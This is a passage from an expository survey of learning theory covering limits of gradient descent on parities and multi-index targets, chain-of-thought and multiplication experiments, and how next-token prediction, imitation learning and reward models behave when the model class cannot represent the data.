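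The result has the same distribution as an ordinary random example, so the learner can collect as many as it needs and run any algorithm on them. Yang's honest oracle doesn't allow this, because it uses fresh examples for every yes-or-no query and the learner never gets two bits of the same example. A gradient, by contrast, contains one average per parameter, all from the same batch.

Full gradient descent on a training set of m examples has the same power if ρ is below 1/(8m). The results also hold for agnostic learning, because the imitation has almost the same loss as the original learner on every data distribution. SGD on a custom network could therefore presumably run Guo and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm for a heavily biased neuron on suitably rounded data.

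### Ordinary starting weights

Networks in practice start from random weights, which contain no hidden program. *On the non-universality of deep learning*, by Abbe and Boix-Adserà, shows that training from such weights is again limited. The result relies on the cryptographic assumption that learning noisy parities is hard, instead of on statistical queries. The inputs are d random signs, and the label is the sum of the signs modulo 8 plus Gaussian noise. Under the assumption, SGD cannot learn this function in polynomial time on a fully connected network of any depth with Gaussian starting weights.

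The proof relies on symmetry. Flipping the sign of certain coordinates in every example, along with the corresponding first-layer weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and the flipped starting weights are just as likely as the original ones. So if SGD could learn the original function, it could also learn all 2ᵈ versions with an unknown set of flipped coordinates, which is as hard as learning noisy parities. The result also holds for batches and for repeated passes over the data.

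### SGD as a random walk

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved limits for standard SGD that need neither an oracle nor a cryptographic assumption. They study targets that depend on the input only through a few hidden directions. For a single neuron, the gradient at step t is a_t·x_t, where the number a_t depends on the current weights, the input and the label. After T steps, the weights are

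w_T = w₀ − η·Σ a_t·x_t.

If the inputs are Gaussian and a_t is a constant a, this is a random walk with no preferred direction. Its component along a hidden direction u grows like ηa√T, and its total length grows like ηa√(dT). Their ratio stays near 1/√d, as it would for a random vector, so the weights never line up with u.

In real training, a_t depends on x_t, and a few examples with very large a_t could push the weights towards u. Barzilai and Shamir bound this effect using the *gradient condition number* κ. For one neuron, κ is the largest possible value of a_t² divided by the smallest average value of a_t² at any step of the run. They prove that the alignment with u stays below about √(κ/d), up to logarithmic factors, until the population gradient has had time to accumulate.

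The time this takes depends on the length s of the population gradient at that low level of alignment. After T steps, the gradient's contribution has grown in proportion to Ts, while the random steps along u add up to only about √T. The gradient's contribution therefore becomes the larger of the two after about 1/s² steps.

A target's information exponent k is the lowest degree at which it has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. For such a target, s is about d^(−(k−1)/2), so SGD needs about d^(k−1) examples. A separate argument shows that SGD needs at least about d examples even when k = 1, so the general bound is about d^max(k−1, 1). Researchers already had such bounds for correlational queries and for a version of SGD that takes tiny steps and rescales the weights after each one. The new theorem covers SGD with much larger steps, up to about 1/√d, and without rescaling.

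Barzilai and Shamir also study the periodic target sin(⟨u,x⟩), where u has length √d. At d = 10,000, it completes a cycle every 0.06 units along u, so its positive and negative parts cancel almost exactly in any average against a smooth function. Its correlation with the coordinate along u is √d·e^(−d/2), or about 2 × 10⁻²¹ at d = 100. The information exponent is 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from how small the gradient is.

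For large enough dimension d, SGD on a two-layer network leaves the loss almost unchanged for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds even if every neuron uses a sine activation, which gives it the same form as the target. Other methods can learn noise-free periodic functions efficiently, so the model class and the data do not explain the failure. The bound is only about 22,000 steps at d = 1,000, but it exceeds 10⁴³ at d = 1,000,000.

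Both applications assume Gaussian inputs, one fresh example per step, and the correlation loss −y·f(x), which omits the f(x)² term of the squared loss. Larger batches are expected to reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples. Reusing data or transforming the labels can still do better than these limits, as in the work of Dandi, Lee and their colleagues.

The theorem holds for deep networks only if κ stays bounded. Barzilai and Shamir prove this bound only for two-layer networks with standard activations. In Abbe and Sandon's special network, the gradients of some neurons vanish at certain times and κ becomes infinite, so the theorem does not contradict their universality result. Whether κ can become large in ordinary networks is an open question.

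The theorem also gives little information about neurons that are rarely active. If a ReLU neuron is active on a fraction q of inputs, then a_t is zero on the rest, so κ is at least 1/q. With a unit weight vector, 1/q is about 740 at a bias of −3 and 3.5 million at −5. The theorem requires d to be larger than a multiple of κ², and κ² is at least about 550,000 in the first case and 10¹³ in the second. Guo and Vijayaraghavan's correlational bound is therefore the stronger result for such neurons, even though its link to real SGD is looser.

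### Predictions that are too pessimistic

Barzilai and Shamir also collected problems on which standard gradient methods do better than statistical-query bounds predict. In one, the learner must estimate the average of random d × d matrices that never stretch a vector. The bound suggests that the number of examples must grow as a power of d, but averaging about log d matrices is enough, and SGD can compute that average. In another, the learner must find a vector v from examples that each consist of the matrix vvᵀ plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry. The bound suggests that this takes d² examples, but gradient methods need about d. They start near a point where the gradient is tiny, so an adversarial oracle can replace it with zero, but random noise leaves some of the signal intact.

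In their own example, the label equals one unknown coordinate of a vector of d random signs. With a million coordinates, 30 examples are enough to find the right one with 99.9% probability, because a wrong coordinate matches all 30 labels about once in a billion times. SGD on a suitable two-layer network needs only about log d steps. But if each query returns a whole vector, with an error of up to τ in Euclidean length, a learner needs at least τ²d/2 queries.

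Much of the mismatch in this example comes from measuring the error by the length of the whole vector. If the learner instead queries each coordinate separately with a tolerance of 0.5, about 170 examples are enough to answer all million queries. The example therefore shows that the number of queries shouldn't be equated with the number of examples or training steps, more than it shows that statistical queries always mislead.

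### Parity experiments

Experiments with ordinary networks agree with the theory on parities. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons on the parity of a random subset of d bits. These networks can represent every parity, but accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 training did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

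In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues had much more success with inputs of up to 30 bits, because their parities involved only two, three or four positions. They tested 15 network designs with three loss functions and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Every combination had at least one step size at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Training also worked when they flipped some labels at random.

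The difference comes from the number of possible targets. There are 27,405 ways to choose four positions out of 30, but the 30 positions have about a billion subsets of all sizes, and a random subset typically has about 15 positions. Barak and colleagues found that the number of steps grew roughly like n^O(k) for k positions out of n, which is close to the statistical-query limit. The growth became steeper on larger problems.

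The weights on the right positions grew steadily while the accuracy stayed near chance, and then the accuracy rose abruptly. SGD was not just guessing subsets at random, since random guessing would sometimes succeed almost immediately and no run did.

### Intermediate steps

Labels for intermediate results can make a hard parity easy to learn. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. With only the final label, training made no progress in 20,000 steps once k was large enough. They gave a second network the slope of each line as an extra label, and it did far better in 2,500 steps.

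More recent work studies this effect in *transformers*, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A language model can write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such steps make a hidden parity of k positions efficiently learnable. The steps multiply the k bits in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one value is left. During training, the model receives the correct value of every product.

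With intermediate labels, each training target is a parity of just two earlier values. For a parity of 16 positions out of 32, there are about 600 million possible sets of positions, but at most about 1,000 possible pairs for each target, and correlational queries can easily find the right one. This is consistent with the lower bound because the intermediate labels contain information that the final labels lack, and whoever supplies them has to know the hidden positions.

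Huang and colleagues then remove the intermediate values one level at a time, so that deeper layers of the network learn to compute them. After log₂ k stages, or four for k = 16, the model gives the answer in a single pass through its layers, with no written steps. The proof uses a simplified transformer with a built-in function for multiplying two bits. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer. The architecture could represent the final network before training began, so showing that a single pass can compute a function does not show that training can find the weights for it.

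Intermediate steps do not always make training easy. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), the gradient vanished when a one-layer transformer trained only on the steps for computing the parity of a whole sequence. The researchers had to add another term to the loss to get training started.

The parity of all the bits is a single known target, so the counting argument for hidden parities doesn't apply to it. This parity can still be hard to learn from ordinary starting weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for it with a chain of thought than without one.

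### Multiplication

Multiplication is likewise a single fixed function, so no statistical-query bound of this kind explains why it is hard to learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers.

| Training method | Layers | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2 | about 1% |
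| Answers only | 12 | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Answers, plus a loss for predicting running sums | 2 | 99% |

The two-layer model that failed has the same architecture as the one that reached 100%, so the model class is rich enough. When trained on answers alone, the model quickly learns the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the third from last, but it never learns the four in between. Each of those four depends on many products of single digits. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten.

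The running sums make these dependencies explicit. For each digit of the answer, the model has to predict the sum of the relevant digit products plus the carry. In 12 × 34, the sum for the tens is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1.

This is evidence of an obstacle to one training method at a small scale, not of an absolute limit. Bai and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% accuracy. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of the calculation involves only neighboring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

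The networks in all of these parity and multiplication experiments could represent the target. None of the experiments trained a rarely active neuron on labels from outside its class, which is the setting of Guo and Vijayaraghavan's lower bound. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about misspecified problems.

### Learning from gradients and solving by reasoning

The bounds limit how labeled examples can change a model's weights, but not what a trained model can work out when it writes a chain of thought or runs a program.

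He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how much the chain of written steps contributes. Their main task is to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects into one, with 60 possible answers. According to He and colleagues, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do much better than guessing on long sequences in a single pass, however it was trained. Small transformers that learned to write the result after each rearrangement solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did not remove this dependence on the chain.

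A single pass can in principle solve another task, which has 60 possible answers, but models trained without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the long sequences right. This failure comes from training, unlike the first, which comes from the model class.

Larger language models also rely on their chains of thought. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 62% of problems with four rearrangements when it could write a chain of thought, and at most 3% when filler replaced it. On two sets of mathematics problems, removing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of several open models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

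Bai and colleagues note that commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using tools. Similarly, a language model that can run code and is given 110 noise-free examples of a parity on 100 bits in its input could write and run a short Gaussian elimination program to find the hidden positions almost immediately. This would not violate any bound on gradient descent, because no gradient is computed from the labels. If the same labels reached the model only through noisy population gradients, the statistical-query bound would apply in full, even to a model that can already carry out Gaussian elimination, because the bound holds for any starting weights.

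## What happens when a sequence model cannot represent its training data?

Standard training can produce a sequence model far worse than the best one in its class, and the gap can grow in proportion to sequence length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They also showed that a learner with unlimited computing time could avoid this growth with length, while efficient algorithms probably cannot avoid it entirely. In the models they study, gradient-based training finds the optimum of its objective, but that optimum can be a poor model when the class cannot represent the training data.

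### Next-token prediction

A sequence model takes a context x, such as a prompt, and assigns a probability to every sequence of H tokens (words or pieces of words). It does so one token at a time:

π(a₁, …, a_H | x) = π₁(a₁ | x) · π₂(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · π_H(a_H | x, a₁, …, a_{H−1}).

*Next-token prediction* with the *log loss* chooses the model in the class with the smallest total of −log π_h(a_h | x, a₁, …, a_{h−1}) over all tokens in the training data. A token adds 0.69 to this total if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1/100. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so the total for one sequence is minus the logarithm of that sequence's probability.

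Rohatgi and colleagues judge the trained model by its *squared Hellinger distance* from the true distribution. For distributions P and Q, this is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(s) − √Q(s))²,

where s runs over all combinations of a context and a sequence. It is 0 if P and Q are the same and 2 if they have no outcome in common. For any score between 0 and 1 that rates outputs, the average scores under P and Q differ by at most D. A squared distance of 0.0001 therefore limits the difference to 0.01, whether the score measures style or the correctness of a proof.

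OPT is now the smallest squared distance between the true distribution and any model in the class. An algorithm has *approximation factor* C if the model it outputs has squared distance at most C·OPT from the true distribution, plus a statistical error that goes to zero as the number of training sequences n grows.

### Why length matters under misspecification

If the class has N models and one of them is the true distribution, next-token prediction returns a model with

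D² ≤ 2·log(N/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million models, 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0037 whether the sequences have ten tokens or ten thousand. Length can still enter through N, for example if the model has separate parameters for each position.

The proof compares the probabilities that models assign to whole sequences. A wrong model at squared distance D² from the truth has at most a (1 − D²/2)ⁿ chance of assigning the n training sequences a higher probability than the true model does, and this bound does not contain H. The argument requires the true distribution to be one of the candidates. Under misspecification it is not, so the selected model only needs to assign the data a higher probability than other imperfect models do.

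Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, 0 and 1, and three kinds of prompt. The correct response to common and uncommon prompts is a string of H zeros, and the correct response to rare prompts is a string of H ones. The class contains two models:

- Model A is perfect except on rare prompts, where it picks every token by a fair coin flip.
- Model B is perfect except on uncommon prompts, where it gets the first token wrong with probability 1/5.

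Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is rare, and that the share of uncommon prompts is 0.0000693·H.

| Length H | Log loss of A | Log loss of B | D² of A | D² of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.15 |

Training selects B every time, although B's squared distance is 7, 73 and 730 times A's. On a rare prompt, each of the H tokens adds 0.69 to A's log loss, so the total grows with H, but the squared distance on that prompt cannot exceed 2. In general, if the best model has a squared distance of ε², next-token prediction can return a model with a squared distance of order ε²H, until this reaches a constant.

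The log loss ranks the two models in the wrong order, even though the class contains a good model and the data are sufficient to identify it. More data would not change the ranking, since these are the average losses over the whole distribution, and optimizing over two models is easy.

The factor also depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct tokens. If A gave them probability 1/W on rare prompts instead of 1/2, the factor could grow like H·log W. Without a limit on W, the log loss has no finite approximation factor.

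### A constant factor with unlimited computation

Statisticians had already developed a method that tolerates misspecification, the *ρ-estimator* of Baraud, Birgé and Sart. It compares each model P with each rival Q by adding up

(√Q(s) − √P(s)) / (√Q(s) + √P(s))

over the training sequences s. A positive total favors the rival. The ρ-estimator returns the model whose worst total against any rival is smallest.

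Each term in the ρ-estimator's comparison lies between −1 and 1, so one very improbable sequence cannot determine the result. For H = 1,000, the term comparing model A with B is almost 1 on rare prompts and −0.056 on uncommon ones. The average over all prompts is about −0.004, so the estimator chooses A.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator has a constant approximation factor for every model class and a statistical error about as small as in the realizable case. The constant in their proof is 68, so the guarantee is most useful for long sequences.

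Comparing N models in pairs takes on the order of N²nH steps. This is easy for ten models but infeasible for a class with many parameters, since 100 parameters that can each take ten values give N = 10¹⁰⁰. Gradient methods offer no simple shortcut, because finding the model that does best against its worst-case rival is not a convex problem in the parameters.

### Repairing the log loss

Ordinary log loss has an approximation factor of about H·log(W)/δ, where W is now an upper bound on the ratio of a token's probability under the true distribution to its probability under any model in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues improve the dependence on δ and on W separately.

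The factor 1/δ arises because a small dataset may happen to include a rare prompt, and one such prompt can change which model is selected. To reduce this risk, one can train several models on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator to choose among them on the remaining data. Each model is good with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that all eight of eight models fail is less than 0.4%. This procedure leaves a factor of about H·log W.

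To remove W, the learner needs to know the probability that the true process gave to each training token. It has this information when the data come from a large model that a developer wants to *distill* into a smaller one. The learner then replaces each π_h in the log loss with

(1 − λ)·π_h + λ·π*_h,

where π* is the large model and λ = 1/(H²n). For H = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this limits the extra loss from any token to about 23. With both repairs, the factor is about H·log(Hn).

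One sequence can still add 23,000 to the loss. Averaging the probabilities of whole sequences instead of single tokens would limit the extra loss to log 2, or 0.69, per sequence. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this method has a constant approximation factor, but they know of no efficient way to implement it.

### The next-token barrier

Using a different per-token loss would not reduce the factor much below H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this, even with unlimited data, for every method that chooses the model's behavior at position h using only the true distribution of the first h tokens and the choices it made for earlier positions. When each position has its own parameters, this includes every method that minimizes a sum of per-token losses.

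In this construction, the context x is a random string of H bits, and the correct response is always the same unknown string z. At each position h, the learner must guess the whole of z. The model outputs bit h of that guess, or an error symbol if x equals the guess or the earlier tokens contradict it.

If every guess is z, the model fails only when x = z, which has probability 2^(−H). If the guesses agree with the bits seen so far but differ later, the model fails whenever x equals any of them, so its error is proportional to the number of different guesses. At position h, the learner has access to only the first h bits of z, and the next bit differs from its current guess half the time. For H = 100, even the best strategy makes about 50 different guesses on average. A learner with access to whole sequences before choosing could guess z at every position.

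In this construction, OPT is only 2^(−H), about 10⁻³⁰ for H = 100, so the extra error has no practical importance. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a similar barrier holds for larger OPT. For the log loss itself, the example with models A and B shows a factor of order H at realistic error levels. The barrier is also less informative about transformers, which use the same parameters at every position.

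*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a related bound for learners that imitate continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, after rounding them to a grid. If the learner fits each step without data from later steps, its error is, in general, on the order of H times the sum of the statistical and rounding errors.

### Hardness for linear models

An efficient method that does not use per-token losses might still do better. To study this possibility, Rohatgi and colleagues use *autoregressive linear models*, in which

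π_h(a_h | x, a₁, …, a_{h−1}) is proportional to exp(⟨θ, φ(x, a₁, …, a_h)⟩).

Here φ is a known function that turns the text so far into d numbers, and θ is the vector of weights to learn. The last layer of a language model computes token probabilities in much the same way, but the model also learns φ.

For these models, the log likelihood (the negative of the log loss) is a concave function of θ, so every local maximum is global. The gradient for one token is the feature vector φ of the observed token minus the average feature vector under the current model. If θ and φ have length at most B, the average log likelihood per token after T steps of gradient ascent is within 2B²/√T of the maximum. For B = 1, ten thousand steps reduce the gap to at most 0.02. Gradient ascent therefore learns the true model efficiently in the realizable case. Under misspecification, it achieves an approximation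 factor of about H if the learner adds the selection step with the ρ-estimator.

Doing much better is hard if it is hard to learn noisy parities, a problem that cryptographers call *Learning Parities with Noise* (LPN). Rohatgi and colleagues assume that for parities of n random signs this takes nearly exponential time in n. They then prove that no polynomial-time algorithm has a factor of

e^((log m)^(1−c)), where m is the larger of d and H,

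for any constant c > 0. This expression grows more slowly than any power of m. For m = 1,000,000 and c = 1/2, it is about 41, compared with 1,000 for √m. The theorem therefore leaves open an efficient algorithm with a factor of √H, or one whose factor depends on d instead of H. It covers improper learners, but not learners that can see the true token probabilities.

The proof adapts Diakonikolas and colleagues' argument that a single neuron is hard to learn on arbitrary inputs. The context consists of n random signs, and each of the H tokens equals a hidden parity of those signs with probability slightly above 1/2. If H = 10,000 and each token equals the parity 51% of the time, a majority vote over the tokens is correct about 98% of the time. A single token gives almost no information about the parity, so a linear model with small weights can approximate each token's distribution closely.

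The features in φ are products of up to t signs, where t is somewhat larger than √n. Some polynomial in these features equals the parity whenever the sum of the hidden signs is between −t and t. With n = 10,000 and t = 400, this holds for at least 99.9% of inputs, so OPT is at most 0.0013. A learner with a small enough factor must then come close to the true distribution. Majority votes over samples from its model would reveal the parity, which would solve LPN.

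### Trading computation for accuracy

When there are only two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the factor to order H/K by learning K tokens at a time. Their algorithm cuts each sequence into H/K blocks and treats everything before a block as context. Within a block, it uses an improper version of the ρ-estimator, which makes the search for the best model convex by allowing a larger class of functions. Each block has a constant factor, and the errors add up across the H/K blocks.

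For fixed K and bounded features, the running time is polynomial, but the exponent grows with K. Up to constants in the exponent, the numbers of examples and steps grow like (2ᴷ·H/ε)ᴷ, where ε is the additional error allowed. For H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10¹¹ at K = 2 and 10³² at K = 5. Choosing K = H^(1/3) reduces the factor from H to order H^(2/3), but the running time becomes roughly exponential in H^(2/3). The method shows that the factor of H is not a strict limit for efficient algorithms, but it is far too slow for real language models.

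### The right search for the wrong objective

For the heavily biased neuron, gradient descent may fail to find the best neuron, which by definition has the lowest squared loss. For autoregressive linear models, gradient ascent finds the model with the lowest log loss, but that model may be far from the best in Hellinger distance. No efficient algorithm is known for the objectives that guarantee a Hellinger distance within a constant factor of the best. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve that guarantee from sequences alone.

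Log loss is therefore like the convex surrogate for a ReLU neuron, except that its approximation factor grows with H instead of staying constant. Developers also fit reward models by maximum likelihood, so these too can converge to the wrong member of their class.

Whether the log loss is the wrong objective depends on how one measures error. In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(P*(s)/Q(s)) over sequences s from the true distribution P*. Minimizing the log loss is the same as minimizing this divergence, and the approximation factor can then be arbitrarily close to 1. The length H appears only in the statistical error, which is of order H·log(N)/n when the models share parameters across positions and the token probabilities satisfy a fixed bound. Xu and colleagues conclude that the factor of H comes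 from measuring error in Hellinger distance.

By this measure, B is the better model in the example, because its KL divergence equals its log loss. For H = 1,000, which model is better in practice depends on how the output is used. If one wrong token ruins a response, as it can in a proof or a program, A fails on 0.01% of prompts and B on 1.4%. If the score is the share of correct tokens, A loses 0.005% on average and B 0.0014%. The Hellinger distance protects against the worst possible score, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too pessimistic when the score has a known structure. They also point out that KL divergence can be infinite for a model that is almost perfect in Hellinger distance.

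*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) assumes that the true score belongs to a known class and aims for a model that performs well under every score in that class.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

Next-token prediction is a form of *imitation learning*, in which a student learns to copy an expert. The learning is *offline* if the student sees only the expert's outputs, and *online* if the expert evaluates the student's own outputs, for example by giving the probability it assigns to each one.

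*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared offline and online imitation learning on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. A small language model improved with reinforcement learning served as a realizable expert. A copy of the original model matched this expert after training only on the expert's outputs, and online training brought no further gain. With experts from outside the model's class, such as a much larger model that solved over 95% of the problems in one test, offline training fell well short of the expert. This fits the theory, but part of the shortfall may be approximation error, since the experiment does not show how well the best possible student would do.

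Zhang and colleagues also prove that offline learning can fail for lack of information, even when the whole response counts as a single step. The expert may rarely produce a response that the student can imitate. If it does so once in 10,000 responses, 1,000 demonstrations will usually contain none. In online learning, the student can propose such a response and learn the probability the expert assigns to it. This helps only if the expert's probabilities agree with the true reward, or differ from it in ways that the student cannot reproduce.

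Errors in the demonstrations can also make a realizable problem misspecified. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies an expert whose outputs contain random errors. Offline learning can then depend exponentially on sequence length, while online learning avoids this dependence.

Online training can still optimize a poor objective. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies students that cannot fully represent their teacher and measures error by KL(student‖teacher), which penalizes outputs that the teacher would rarely produce. Common methods collect outputs from the current student and choose the next student by how well it matches the teacher's predictions at each point in those outputs. In one construction, a bad student often begins its outputs in a way that a good student almost never would, and the good student matches the teacher poorly after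 such a beginning. The good student therefore scores worse on the bad student's outputs, and training keeps the bad student.

Liu and colleagues correct this by weighting each beginning by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the current student, capped at 1. If the candidate would begin that way once in 10,000 times and the current student does so half the time, the weight is 0.0002. Their method also limits the loss from any one output. With both changes, it has an approximation factor of order B, where B limits how unevenly the error can be spread over outputs. They prove that no method with the same statistical efficiency can do better in general. B may grow in proportion to H, so the factor can still depend on length.

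## What does a reward model learn when the true reward is outside its class?

With enough data, maximum likelihood finds the reward in the model class whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices. If the true reward is outside the class, the learned reward depends on which outputs people compared, and it can rank the worst output first.

### The closest reward in the class

Suppose people prefer output a to output b with probability p, and a model predicts this with probability q. As with sequence models, minimizing the log loss means minimizing the KL divergence, which for this pair is

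KL(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero only when q = p. With unlimited data, training therefore minimizes the sum

Σ n(a,b)·KL(p(a,b)‖q(a,b)),

where n(a,b) is the number of times people compared a with b. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe this kind of fit as a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express, with the comparison counts as weights.

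If the true reward is in the class, every error term can be zero at once, so how often people compared each pair doesn't affect the learned reward, as long as the comparisons link all the outputs. If the true reward is outside the class, some predictions must be wrong, and the fit is less accurate on the pairs that people rarely compared.

### An example with three responses

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards 0, 2 and 1. The reward model's only input is one feature, such as length, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Its score is r = θ × feature, so it can learn that longer is better or that shorter is better, but not that medium is best. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, so they prefer B to A 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Nobody compares A with C.

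The features differ by 1 in both kinds of pair, so the model predicts that the longer response wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training sets this probability equal to the share of all comparisons that the longer response wins. The longer response wins 88.1% of the A–B pairs but 26.9% of the B–C pairs, so if B–C pairs make up a fraction s of the data, it wins a share 0.881 − 0.612·s overall. This share falls below one half, making θ negative, once s exceeds about 62%.

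| Share of B–C pairs | θ | Scores of A, B and C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0, 2.00, 4.00 | C, B, A |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0, 0.30, 0.60 | C, B, A |
| 80% | −0.44 | 0, −0.44, −0.88 | A, B, C |
| 100% | −1.00 | 0, −1.00, −2.00 | A, B, C |

The reward model can never rank B first, because B's score is always halfway between the scores of A and C. That part of the failure is approximation error. But the class does contain rewards that rank C above A, and when 80% of the training pairs compare B with C, training instead produces a reward that ranks A, the worst response, first.

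Neither a lack of data nor a computational failure explains this choice. The comparisons are clean and unlimited, and they show that B beats A by 2 and C by 1, so C beats A by 1. The loss is convex in a single parameter, and gradient descent finds its minimum, although finding the closest reward can be hard for richer classes.

A test on held-out comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem. With 80% B–C pairs, a model with negative θ predicts 61% of the choices correctly and one with positive θ only 39%, even though the negative θ is worse for choosing a response.

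In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) derive the training objective needed to produce a good final system. Unlike maximum likelihood, it weights pairs by how often the final system would produce them and penalizes squared errors in reward differences rather than errors in choice probabilities. If the final system still produces A, B and C about equally often, this objective gives θ = 0.5 whatever the mix of recorded pairs, so C ranks first. However, it requires the true reward differences, which a learner can estimate directly only if people compare the same pairs many times.

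### Preferences that no scores fit

A reward model can be misspecified even if it can give each output any score, because people may not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that n outputs have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters. For 10 outputs, 9 parameters must fit 45 probabilities.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from fitting. Let f(a,b) = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds that people prefer a to b. Under the Bradley–Terry model this equals r(a) − r(b), so for any three outputs

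f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a) = 0.

The *triangle-curl* is the average square of this sum over random triples. It is zero exactly when some set of scores reproduces all the preferences.

Cycles violate the condition, and so do some preferences with a consistent order. Suppose people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each 73% of the time. All three log-odds are 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. For scores to fit the first two preferences exactly, people would have to prefer X to Z 88% of the time. The closest scores predict 66%, 66% and 80%, which still ranks X, Y and Z correctly. If people instead prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each 73% of the time, the closest scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair.

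Wills and colleagues prove that the best achievable log loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor by at most

(1/8)·(score error) + (1/24)·(triangle-curl).

The score error is the smallest mean squared error the class can achieve in matching the best-fitting score differences. A larger network can make this error as small as desired but does not change the triangle-curl. If X, Y and Z are equally common, the second term is 0.009 for the consistent order and 0.083 for the cycle, and the actual excess losses are about 0.007 and 0.074. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

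For a network trained on a finite sample, the upper bound also includes a term for estimation error, and any optimization error adds to the total. In this setting, the approximation error in Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition has two parts, one from a score class that is too small and one from preferences that no scores can represent.

Choices can also fit the Bradley–Terry model without the scores measuring value in any deeper sense. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if the preferred and rejected outputs in a dataset are independent given the prompt, an output's learned score is the logarithm of its frequency among preferred outputs divided by its frequency among rejected ones. An output that makes up 3% of the preferred outputs and 1% of the rejected ones gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1.

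### Comparisons that hide the cost of a mistake

In the example with A, B and C, the comparisons show how much better one response is than another, because under the Bradley–Terry model people choose more consistently when the difference is larger. Bhatia and colleagues drop that assumption. In their setting, an answer indicates only which option is better, and the rate of wrong answers can be anything below some fixed limit under one half, regardless of the size of the difference.

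Each decision in each situation has an unknown utility between 0 and 1, and the learner wants the decision rule in its class with the highest average utility. If some rule in the class makes the best decision in every situation, the learner can find it just by comparing decisions within each situation. If every rule makes mistakes, the learner also needs to know which mistakes lose the least utility, as in the earlier example of the stop sign and the post-box.

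Suppose two situations are equally common and every rule in the class gets exactly one of them right. Being right adds 1 to the reward in one situation and 0.2 in the other. Comparisons within each situation have the same results whichever situation matters more, so the learner has to guess which one does, however many comparisons it collects. A wrong guess lowers the average reward by 0.4.

A *k-comparison* shows a person k situations with two lists of decisions and asks which list has the higher total utility. For two possible decisions per situation, Bhatia and colleagues use such questions as follows:

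1. For each of n sampled situations, ask which decision is better.
2. Compare situations in pairs to find the one where the right decision matters most.
3. For every other situation, compare k/2 copies of it with a varying number of copies of the most important one. Each answer halves the range in which its importance can lie.
4. Choose the rule in the class with the highest total estimated utility.

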